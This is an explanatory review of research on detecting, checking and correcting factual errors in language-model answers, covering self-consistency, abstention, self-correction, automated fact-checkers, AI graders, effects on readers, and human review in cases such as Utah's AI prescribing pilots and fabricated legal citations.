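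Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this changes how their errors are distributed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off, so nothing else about each model differed. Each model answered every problem in five mathematics and multiple-choice tests eight times. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the larger model on one mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

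Reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement remained a good signal, though slightly weaker. On four of the tests, its AUROC for the smaller model was 0.87 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. Mathematics problems differ from questions about people and events, so the size of the effect may not carry over to factual answers.

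In long answers, one false claim can make the next look certain, because a model generates each word from everything it has written so far. Suppose Solberg's biography also mentions her age in 1979. The model will probably give 31, which fits the false birth year, and repeated attempts will agree. In answers from four Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first false claim in a run with those directly after it. There were nearly four times as many later claims, and their semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower. A checker that samples each claim with the preceding text in place can therefore miss most of a run of errors, even if it catches the first.

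### Answering only when confidence is high

A system can use any of these signals to decide which questions to answer. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all, an error rate of 40%. If it answers only the 20 it is most confident about and gets 2 wrong, its error rate is 10%. If it answers the top 50 and gets 10 wrong, the error rate is 20%. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among answered questions against coverage, the share of questions answered. A useless signal gives a flat line at 40%. A smaller area under the curve means a better signal.

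Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tested the simplest signal, the average log-probability of the words in a model's answer, which requires no repeated sampling. Its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 across six open models. They then trained each model to output "I'm not sure" on questions where this signal was low and to keep its own answer elsewhere. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model to abstain on questions it had answered wrongly, which requires a dataset of correct answers (labels). A separate model, Gemma 2 27B, marked the answers to 700 test questions about people, places and trivia.

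| Model | Error rate before training | Error rate, trained with labels | Error rate, trained on own confidence | Coverage, trained on own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
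| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

The error rates cover only the questions that were answered. Asaria and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between the two kinds of training for any model. This does not show that the two are equally good, particularly since each model had only one training run of each kind and the small remaining differences in coverage tended to favour the label-free version.

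After training, the models made fewer errors but also left many more questions unanswered. If Llama 3.1 8B answered nearly everything before training, it went from about 55 right and 45 wrong answers per 100 questions to 32 right and 6 wrong, with 62 unanswered. Qwen3 4B answered only 9 questions in 100. The area under the risk–coverage curve, which does not depend on one chosen threshold, was 7 to 28% smaller than for a model that does not choose which questions to answer, which is a modest improvement.

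Consistent errors limit this signal as well. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions received wrong answers that were too confident for the signal to flag. This figure must come from a much looser threshold than the one in the table, where even the worst model got only about 7% of all questions wrong. A strict threshold removes many confident errors, but it also removes most answers.

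### Asking a model to review its own answer

A user can also show a model its answer and ask it to look for mistakes. The model now has a complete answer to test. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found that a model's internal state just after an answer helps predict which errors it will detect, and does so better than word probabilities or the model's stated confidence. The internal state also predicts which errors the model can correct.

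Early results on self-correction were poor. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise their answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so models were never asked to revise an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to review its answer can itself push it towards a different one.

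Newer models do better, especially where an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Reviewing its answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 76% to 94%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, only two of the five models improved significantly, by about 7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11% to 13.5%, but it changed 11% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong, which looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. A birth year resembles the expert questions more than the puzzles, because nothing in the answer shows whether it is right.

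Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its mathematical errors, while the more accurate DeepSeek corrected only 16.7%. But DeepSeek made only about 30 errors, so it corrected five.

One reason a model repeats a mistake is that its earlier answer is still in the conversation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city and then chose again, sometimes after advice from a supposed second model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first choice and 13.1% when they showed it. With its first choice visible and no advice, it never changed its answer. It also gave opposing advice too much weight, much like the model that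 switches from Canberra to Sydney. Asking again in a new conversation removes the influence of the earlier answer, although a changed answer is not necessarily better.

Whether a model corrects an error also depends on who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own earlier text or in the user's message. Across 14 models without built-in reasoning, the rate of correct answers was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when a model's wrong step was presented as if it came from elsewhere. In 10 of 12 settings, the model's rate of explicitly rejecting the step rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

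These experiments used planted errors, and the benefit is much smaller for real ones. Models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of their own natural errors when Tsui presented those errors as a user's. Even before the change, Chen and colleagues' models had often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong step, so the change exposed errors more than it raised accuracy. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted silent corrections as well as explicit ones in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, which may explain why they found that open models often recover from errors inserted into their reasoning.

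If a fact is missing from a model's training text, starting a new conversation or adding the word "Wait" won't supply it, but a search can. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared correction methods and found that those using outside resources gave steadier improvements than self-review alone.

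## How many errors do automated checkers catch, and do their verdicts help readers?

Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. An automated checker catches 80% of the false claims (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones (its false alarm rate). It flags about 88 claims, of which 40 are false, and misses the other 10 false claims.

Deleting every flagged claim would cut the share of false claims from 5% to 1.1%, at the cost of about 48 true ones. Someone who investigated the flags instead would find more than half of them groundless. That proportion gets worse as errors become rarer, even if the checker stays the same:

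| False claims per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | True claims wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 80% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 48 | 46% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 50 | 14% |

A false alarm is a true claim that the checker flags as false, and a more accurate chatbot makes more true claims. If 10 of every 1,000 claims are false, the checker would need a false alarm rate of about 0.8% for half its flags to be right.

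### Scores when the evidence is supplied

Current checkers fall well short of that. LLM-AggreFact is a public benchmark of 29,320 claims from 11 collections. People labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by an accompanying document. The benchmark ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims they catch and the share of supported claims they do not flag. Guessing scores 50%.

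In mid-November 2026, the model nimble-v4-max had the best published average, 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for a checker that their own company sells, a statistical tie. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model, had scored 77.6% a year earlier.

GauntletScore puts questions about each part of a claim to models from different companies, and counts evidence against the claim only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson also scored two of these models alone:

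| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 77.2% | 18.1% | 79.5% |
| Model A alone | 66.6% | 10.9% | 77.9% |
| Model B alone | 66.3% | 11.6% | 77.3% |

These false alarm rates are two to four times the 5% in the opening example. If "unsupported" meant "false", GauntletScore would raise about 211 flags on that example's 1,000 claims, and only 39 would be right. RAGTruth, one of the 11 collections, has a similar mix, with 1,269 unsupported claims among 16,371. GauntletScore did well on it, catching 91% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagging 15% of the others, but that still means about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 wrong ones.

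Scores also vary widely between kinds of text, which averages don't show. GauntletScore reached 91% on one collection and 60% on ExpertQA, where the leading systems all score between 59% and 61%.

Factcheck-Bench (2024), an older benchmark, found that checkers missed nearly 40% of false claims. On the Factcheck-Bench claims included in LLM-AggreFact, GauntletScore and the two single models missed only 11 to 16% of the unsupported ones. But they wrongly flagged 21 to 29% of the supported ones, and they received the evidence instead of having to find it.

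### Scores when the checker must find the evidence

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates political claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings for 6,137 claims. Without outside information, the standard models had a macro-F1 score of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Built-in reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score from 0.27 to about 0.77, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search.

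The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. They concluded that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by reasoning. The design only partly supports this, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the matching summary was among the top six results 98% of the time. A model could score well by finding the claim and copying the rating. That would be useful for recurring rumours, but it does not test whether a model can judge a new claim. Web search gave GPT-4o some of the same advantage, since it linked to PolitiFact's own article for 46% of the claims.

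These models date from early 2025 or before, and six labels are harder to get right than two. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a chatbot using a newer model, GPT-5.1, which searched the web and labelled political headlines true, false or unverifiable. It labelled 80 to 91% of them correctly, depending on the political slant of its sources and on whether the headlines were true. The chatbot was instructed to cite fact-checking sites where possible, so it too could often look up the answer.

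Accuracy figures also depend on how often a checker gives no verdict. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o was the most accurate of five models tested on 61,514 claims, at 73%, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims.

Human fact-checkers do not always agree, which limits what any comparison with them can show. Users of the social network X often tag its chatbot, Grok, under a post to ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. In their first sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite updated figures from 188 posts: 57.9% for Grok and the professionals, and 59.3% among the professionals. Grok may be nearly as good as a professional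 on such posts, but the professionals agree so little that this measure could hardly distinguish a good checker from a mediocre one.

### Health answers

The best results come from a small medical study. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, had two models and three pharmacists judge 20 statements about medicines, half of them false. GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 and OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, on 19. But ten false statements are too few to establish high sensitivity, because a checker that catches only 74% of false claims would still catch all ten about one time in 20.

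The models also checked an answer that GPT-4o had written for a hypothetical woman who thinks she may be pregnant and takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm a fetus. The pharmacists took 18 minutes on average and found 16 claims, rating 13 true and 3 mostly true. GPT-4o took 42 seconds, found 13 claims and rated them all true. Ryan and colleagues reported 86% agreement.

The disagreements concerned safety. One part of the answer advised stopping the drug after a positive pregnancy test, while the conclusion advised stopping at once, as the pharmacists wanted. The answer also understated the importance of folic acid. GPT-4o did not report the contradiction even when the researchers asked it to look for inconsistencies. Since the answer contained no plainly false claim, this part of the study provides little evidence about sensitivity, but it shows that an answer can pass a claim-by-claim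 check and still mislead a patient.

### Why checkers fail

Some failures begin with the search. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a web link in only 14 of its 6,137 checks of PolitiFact claims, which may explain why search did not help it. Search can also turn up planted evidence, since anyone can publish false pages for a chatbot to find. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had recently promoted. The chatbots did "surprisingly well". Thirty questions are too few to rule out occasional failures, but planted stories evidently do not routinely fool current chatbots.

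When an event is very recent, reliable evidence may not exist yet, and older material can look like a match. In July 2025, a photograph of a girl at a community kitchen in Gaza went viral. An Associated Press photographer had just taken it, but Grok told users that it dated from 2014 and showed a Yazidi child escaping from ISIS in Syria. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, users repeated Grok's claim and called for the authentic picture to be flagged as misinformation. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, researchers at the Atlantic Council's DFRLab examined about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and conflicting checks by Grok (*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, 2025). Grok's record from the 2026 war is more mixed. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes cases in which Grok was accurate and cited professional fact-checkers.

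When claims are partly true, checkers can miss unsupported claims or wrongly flag supported ones. One LLM-AggreFact collection pairs news articles with summaries of several sentences, which are often right except for one detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. Model A caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, often because it checked one sentence at a time. On claims from Wikipedia, the same strictness led GauntletScore to wrongly flag 29% of the supported claims, compared with 12% for Model A, often because of a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail.

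A checker can share the mistakes of the model it checks. GPT-4o passed every claim it found in its own answer about isotretinoin, and so did OpenBioLLM-70B, so using a different model is not always enough. Combining several models helps in some cases. When Models A and B in GauntletScore were both confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this settled only a fifth of the claims. For the rest, GauntletScore also consulted a larger model. In a sample of 2,992 claims, the full system scored 80.0% and the larger model alone scored 79.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The full system raised fewer false alarms than the larger model but missed more unsupported claims.

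### AI graders

An AI grader, a language model that marks another model's answers in a test, is a checker whose individual verdicts usually go unread. Its mistakes go straight into the reported score. If e is a model's true claim-level error rate, s the grader's sensitivity and f its false alarm rate, then

measured error rate = s × e + f × (1 − e)

The checker from the opening example would report an error rate of 8.75% for a model whose true rate is 5%. For a model with half as many errors, it would report 6.9%, so an improvement of a half would look like one of about a fifth. A developer who knows s and f can correct for this:

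e = (measured error rate − f) / (s − f)

The correction works only if s and f are the same for the answers being graded as for the answers used to measure them. This assumption is risky because GauntletScore's sensitivity ranged from 58% on news summaries to 93% on Wikipedia claims.

Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025), in *FActBench*, compared graders with medical experts. Eight people with a medical background scored 80 machine-written texts from 1 to 100 for factual correctness. One grader was GPT-4o mini, and another was a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. A third method accepted a claim only if both did. The graders' scores are the percentage of claims accepted:

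| Type of text | Experts | GPT-4o mini | Small model | Both must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research articles | 84.0 | 96.9 | 85.4 | 83.5 |
| Summaries for lay readers | 88.7 | 97.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 |
| Answers based on supplied passages | 87.3 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Answers without supplied passages | 62.7 | 88.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 |

When the text had a source, requiring both graders to accept a claim brought the average within about four points of the experts' average. For answers written without a source, GPT-4o mini was far too lenient and the other two methods were far too strict. Poor evidence is a likely reason, because such answers can contain true statements that appear in neither the reference passages nor Wikipedia. Each row covers only 20 texts, and the graders and experts may have objected to different claims even where their averages were close.

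Graders also have trouble with partial truth. Wack and Warren used Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort Grok's replies by the verdict each gave (true, false, mixed or declined), and two people sorted 100 of the same replies. The graders only had to identify the verdict, not judge whether it was right. The two people agreed on 84% of the replies, and each agreed with Claude on 74%. When a person and Claude both chose "true" or "false", they agreed 96 to 97% of the time. Nearly all the disagreement was over which replies were mixed, a label Claude used more often than the people did.

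A grader with outdated information may also mark a correct answer about a new president as wrong, and one that shares a model's misconception will mark the error as right. A reference answer that people have checked recently protects against both problems, because the grader then only has to compare two texts.

### What readers do with the verdicts

A correct verdict is useful only if it makes people's beliefs more accurate. Nearly all the experiments that test this effect use verdicts on news headlines and social media posts, not flags on a chatbot's own sentences.

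In the best-known study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by people, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed.

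Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when everyone had to see them, but that drop was not statistically significant. Discernment barely changed when ChatGPT's fact-checks were optional.

ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. But it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines, called 4 false and was unsure about 13. Belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure about them. However, people became 11 points more willing to share true headlines that it had confirmed. The human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, where ChatGPT was weakest. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a poor checker more than how people respond to AI itself.

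He and colleagues tested a much better one. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with the GPT-5.1 chatbot and rated it again. Trust changed as follows:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change, first experiment | Change, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
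| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The chatbot helped on the whole because most of its verdicts were right. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from being asked again. An "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's unsure replies had raised belief in them. The wording may matter, because those replies often began with phrases like "It is possible that".

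When the checker wrongly labelled a true headline false, people's trust in it fell about as much as it rose when the checker correctly labelled it true. Half the headlines in both studies were false. If only 5% of claims were false, as in the opening example, the checker would cast doubt on more true claims than false ones. The false claims it misses could also become more believable. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which people rated unlabelled headlines as more accurate when some false headlines carried warnings.

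Other experiments also suggest that people accept AI fact-checks. Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 participants and found that fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew that AI had been involved (*Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*). Renault and colleagues showed chatbot fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and found effects on belief comparable to those in studies of professional fact-checking.

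Political distrust of a chatbot can weaken the effect. In that experiment, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those from Perplexity. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less persuasive when a short message told people it was biased against their side. He et al. found only a small effect of political distance, on true headlines that were unwelcome to the reader.

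On X, Grok's main advantages are speed and coverage. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok typically replied within a minute. Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate, appeared on only 3.3% of the posts, typically seven hours after the first request. Grok also confirms true posts, which Community Notes cannot do publicly. Of the posts it judged either true or false, it called 51% true, so the even mix of true and false claims in the experiments may suit this use quite well. But only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, so most readers had no easy way to notice a wrong verdict. The study did not measure whether people believed the answers.

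The benefit may also be short-lived. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore on real photographs with false captions. Some got links to evidence, some a written explanation, and some a chatbot that took them through the checks. The chatbot improved discernment the most, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. All three made people less willing to share false claims. A week later, without help, the chatbot group had lost its advantage, and in India its performance had declined relative to the control group, even on claims the chatbot had never discussed.

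*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern over a month. People were 21% more accurate at telling real news from fake while an AI system helped them, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items was 15% lower than at the start. The study had only 67 participants, so the size of that decline is uncertain.

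## What can human checking achieve, and where does it fail?

Automated checkers miss some false claims and flag many true ones, so organisations that need accurate answers often leave the final decision to a person. People can consult sources that software can't reach, such as a printed yearbook or a patient's medical history. They can also notice when an answer misleads even though each of its claims is true, as the pharmacists did with GPT-4o's advice on the acne drug isotretinoin.

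### Who checks, and what they see

| Checker | What they see | When they see it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewer | A draft answer, often with details of the case | Before anyone acts on it | Correct or reject it |
| Professional fact-checker | Claims that are spreading in public | After publication | Publish a correction |
| Crowd, as in X's Community Notes | Public posts on one platform | After publication, often by hours | Attach a note to the post |
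| Ordinary user | The answer to their own question | While reading it | Look it up, ignore it or act on it |

Most chatbot answers appear in private conversations, where fact-checkers and the public can't see them. The Decoder, reporting on a BBC study of AI assistants, says different users may get entirely different responses to the same question, so even researchers looking for errors see only some of them. Unless an organisation has arranged for an expert to review an answer, the person who asked is its only human checker.

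People usually ask an AI tool a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice a mistake. When the British consumer organisation Which? tested AI tools on travel questions, Copilot wrongly told passengers that they are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen states, although the law doesn't require it for people travelling without a visa. Neither answer looks odd to someone who doesn't know the rules.

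Professional fact-checkers have skills and sources that most users lack, but they check claims that are already circulating. The British charity Full Fact reported in *What's the harm?* (October 2026) that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. That category includes more than chatbot errors, but it excludes wrong chatbot answers that nobody posted.

On Community Notes, a simple majority of raters would let the larger political camp decide, so X's software looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It models each rating as

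predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the average rating, i(rater) measures how generous the rater is, and i(note) measures how helpful the note is. The two f terms are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that the software infers from past ratings, and their product accounts for support that comes from shared opinions. X shows a note publicly only if i(note) is high enough.

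Suppose 90 raters from one camp (f = 1) call a note helpful, which counts as 1, and 10 from the other (f = −1) call it unhelpful, which counts as 0. The average rating is 0.9, but if μ and i(rater) are zero, the formula fits these ratings with i(note) = 0.5 and f(note) = 0.5. If both camps had called the note helpful, i(note) would be 1. The method filters out partisan notes, but it can also block a true note that one camp dislikes, and it can't catch a mistake that both camps share.

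Since 2025, X has also let AI programs draft notes, which need the same ratings from people before they appear. Drafting a note this way takes almost no human effort, but rating it still takes work, and raters must now judge fluent text that may contain the kinds of errors notes are supposed to correct.

### How many answers can people check?

The number of full-time checkers a service needs is

(answers per day × claims per answer × minutes per claim) / minutes of checking per person per day

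Pharmacists in the study by Ryan and colleagues spent an average of 18 minutes checking an answer in which they found 16 claims, or about 1.1 minutes per claim. At that speed, someone who checks for six hours a day gets through 20 answers. A service that produces a million such answers a day would need 50,000 pharmacists to check them all.

That average is weak evidence because it comes from three pharmacists checking one answer, and they were working in their own field. If each claim took ten minutes because the checker had to find and read a source, the same service would need about 440,000 people. Published fact-checks take even longer because someone must also write and edit them. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) counts just over 750 fact-checks and related pieces in the year, roughly three per working day. The supply of professional fact-checkers is also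 insecure. In its annual report for 2025, the charity warned that fact-checking organisations were under unprecedented pressure and that many may not survive.

Software can reduce the number of claims that people have to check. The automated checker in the earlier example flagged about 88 of every 1,000 claims. If pharmacists review only the flagged claims, the service needs about 4,400 of them instead of 50,000, but they never see the false claims that the checker misses.

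### Sampling and risk-based review

Reviewers can also save time by checking a random sample or by checking the riskiest answers. A random sample estimates how often the system is wrong. If reviewers examine n cases and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, because a system with error rate p produces n correct cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A system that makes no errors in a hundred sampled cases could therefore still have an error rate of up to about 3%.

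If reviewers check a 10% sample of answers, 90% of the errors still reach users. The sample can, however, reveal a fault that recurs. Reviewers have a 65% chance of seeing at least one of ten identical errors, and a 90% chance if there are 22. Most of those errors will have reached users by then, so sampling works best where someone can undo the damage.

Risk-based review spends time where it prevents the most harm. For each answer, a rough measure of the value of a minute's checking is

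(chance of error × harm if wrong × chance the reviewer notices) / minutes needed

Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to notice an error in either of two answers. The first has a 10% chance of being wrong, would do 1 unit of harm if it were, and takes 2 minutes to check. The second has a 1% chance of being wrong, would do 100 units of harm if it were, and takes 10 minutes to check. The reviewer should check the second answer first, because each minute spent on it prevents twice as much expected harm.

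The weak point is the estimate of the chance of error. A model's own uncertainty can inform this estimate, but it is of little or no use for detecting errors the model makes consistently. An organisation that reviews only uncertain answers will probably miss many of those errors, which is a good reason to review a random sample of answers as well.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A programme in Utah combines most of these methods. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the company Nolla Health is allowed to let its AI write new acne prescriptions, with physician review in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which rules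 out isotretinoin capsules and limits the harm a mistake can do.

The stages differ in how many errors physicians catch and when. Suppose 2% of the AI's prescriptions are wrong and physicians recognise every wrong one they review. They would stop about two wrong prescriptions among the first 100 patients. They would find about eight among the next 400, but only after the patients had received them. The following 10,000 would include about 200 wrong prescriptions, and physicians checking a 10% sample would find about 20 of them.

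The thresholds work better for common errors than for rare ones. If the AI made no mistakes in 500 cases, its error rate would probably be below 0.6%, which is reassuring for a skin cream. But if one patient in 1,000 had a dangerous reaction that the AI should have foreseen, there would be a 61% chance that the first 500 cases included no such reaction.

The contract adds incentives that a review schedule can't provide. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla, the company that is party to it, from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It also lets Nolla share data with outside auditors vetted by the state so they can validate its results. The agreement lasts 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement.

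An older Utah pilot shows why outside validation is needed. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes two review stages, covering 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, both longer than Nolla's. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, the AI therefore recommended about 65 renewals that a physician did not support, which review can catch before the prescription goes out.

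The 91% agreement is harder to interpret because Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing and the sample was small. It could mean that the AI was usually right or that physicians tended to go along with it. Having physicians decide some cases before they see the AI's recommendation would help tell these explanations apart. The state's AI office has started an independent review.

In a letter on 20 April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), issued a day later, states that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The board had expertise but could only advise, and the pilot continued.

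### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers can measure it by giving people AI output with known errors and counting how many of those errors they accept.

Participants in the study by He and colleagues gave a chatbot's mistaken "false" verdicts on headlines at least as much weight as its correct ones, but they were warier when it called a false headline true.

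People who seek out AI help may be especially vulnerable to misinformation. When DeVerna and colleagues made ChatGPT's fact-checks optional, participants who chose to view them were more likely to believe false headlines but no more likely to believe true ones. Because participants chose whether to view the fact-checks, the fact-checks may not have caused the difference.

Both experiments tested members of the public, who had little at stake. A doctor or lawyer knows the subject and is responsible for the result, which should make them more careful, but a heavy workload makes careful checking harder. If a review takes 18 minutes and an employer's quota of 60 a day leaves only six minutes for each, the reviewer must take two thirds of the claims on trust. A reviewer who has just approved fifty correct answers also has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

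### Invented citations in court

Courts keep finding citations to cases that don't exist, even though lawyers are well placed to catch a chatbot's invented cases. Lawyers have legal training and access to databases of judgments, they can look up a case by name in a minute or two, and they sign what they file.

The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of such incidents. It listed 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The software company Vaquill reports that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The count had tripled in under ten months, growing by an average of about five entries a day.

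These numbers don't give a failure rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits invented citations that no one noticed and filings that a lawyer corrected in time. Some of the rise may come from wider use of AI or from more alert judges. The database also covers people who represent themselves, who often lack a lawyer's training and tools.

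Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that AI-tainted filings have persisted despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses. One US state has gone further and changed its court rules so that filings must include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Checking accuracy takes more work than checking existence, because a lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists but has to read it to learn whether it supports the argument.

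The output of specialist software also needs checking. UNC Law Library cites research by Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that leading legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33%. A lawyer who trusts such a tool because it links to real judgments may check less than one who uses an ordinary chatbot.

When a lawyer doesn't check an AI-assisted brief, the opposing side and the court have to. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* quotes New York judge Linda Kevins, who warned in January 2026 that such errors waste both groups' time and money. This review does catch errors, because an opponent has a strong motive to find them, but few other readers of AI output have an adversary checking it for them.

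### Deloitte's refunded report

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 to produce. Both organisations had the chance to check it first, but *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) found that the report contained three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to refund part of the fee.

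Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to the errors, according to Newsday (2025). He had no role in the project, but he knew the field, and the report was public. If the department had kept the report internal, the invented references might have gone unnoticed.

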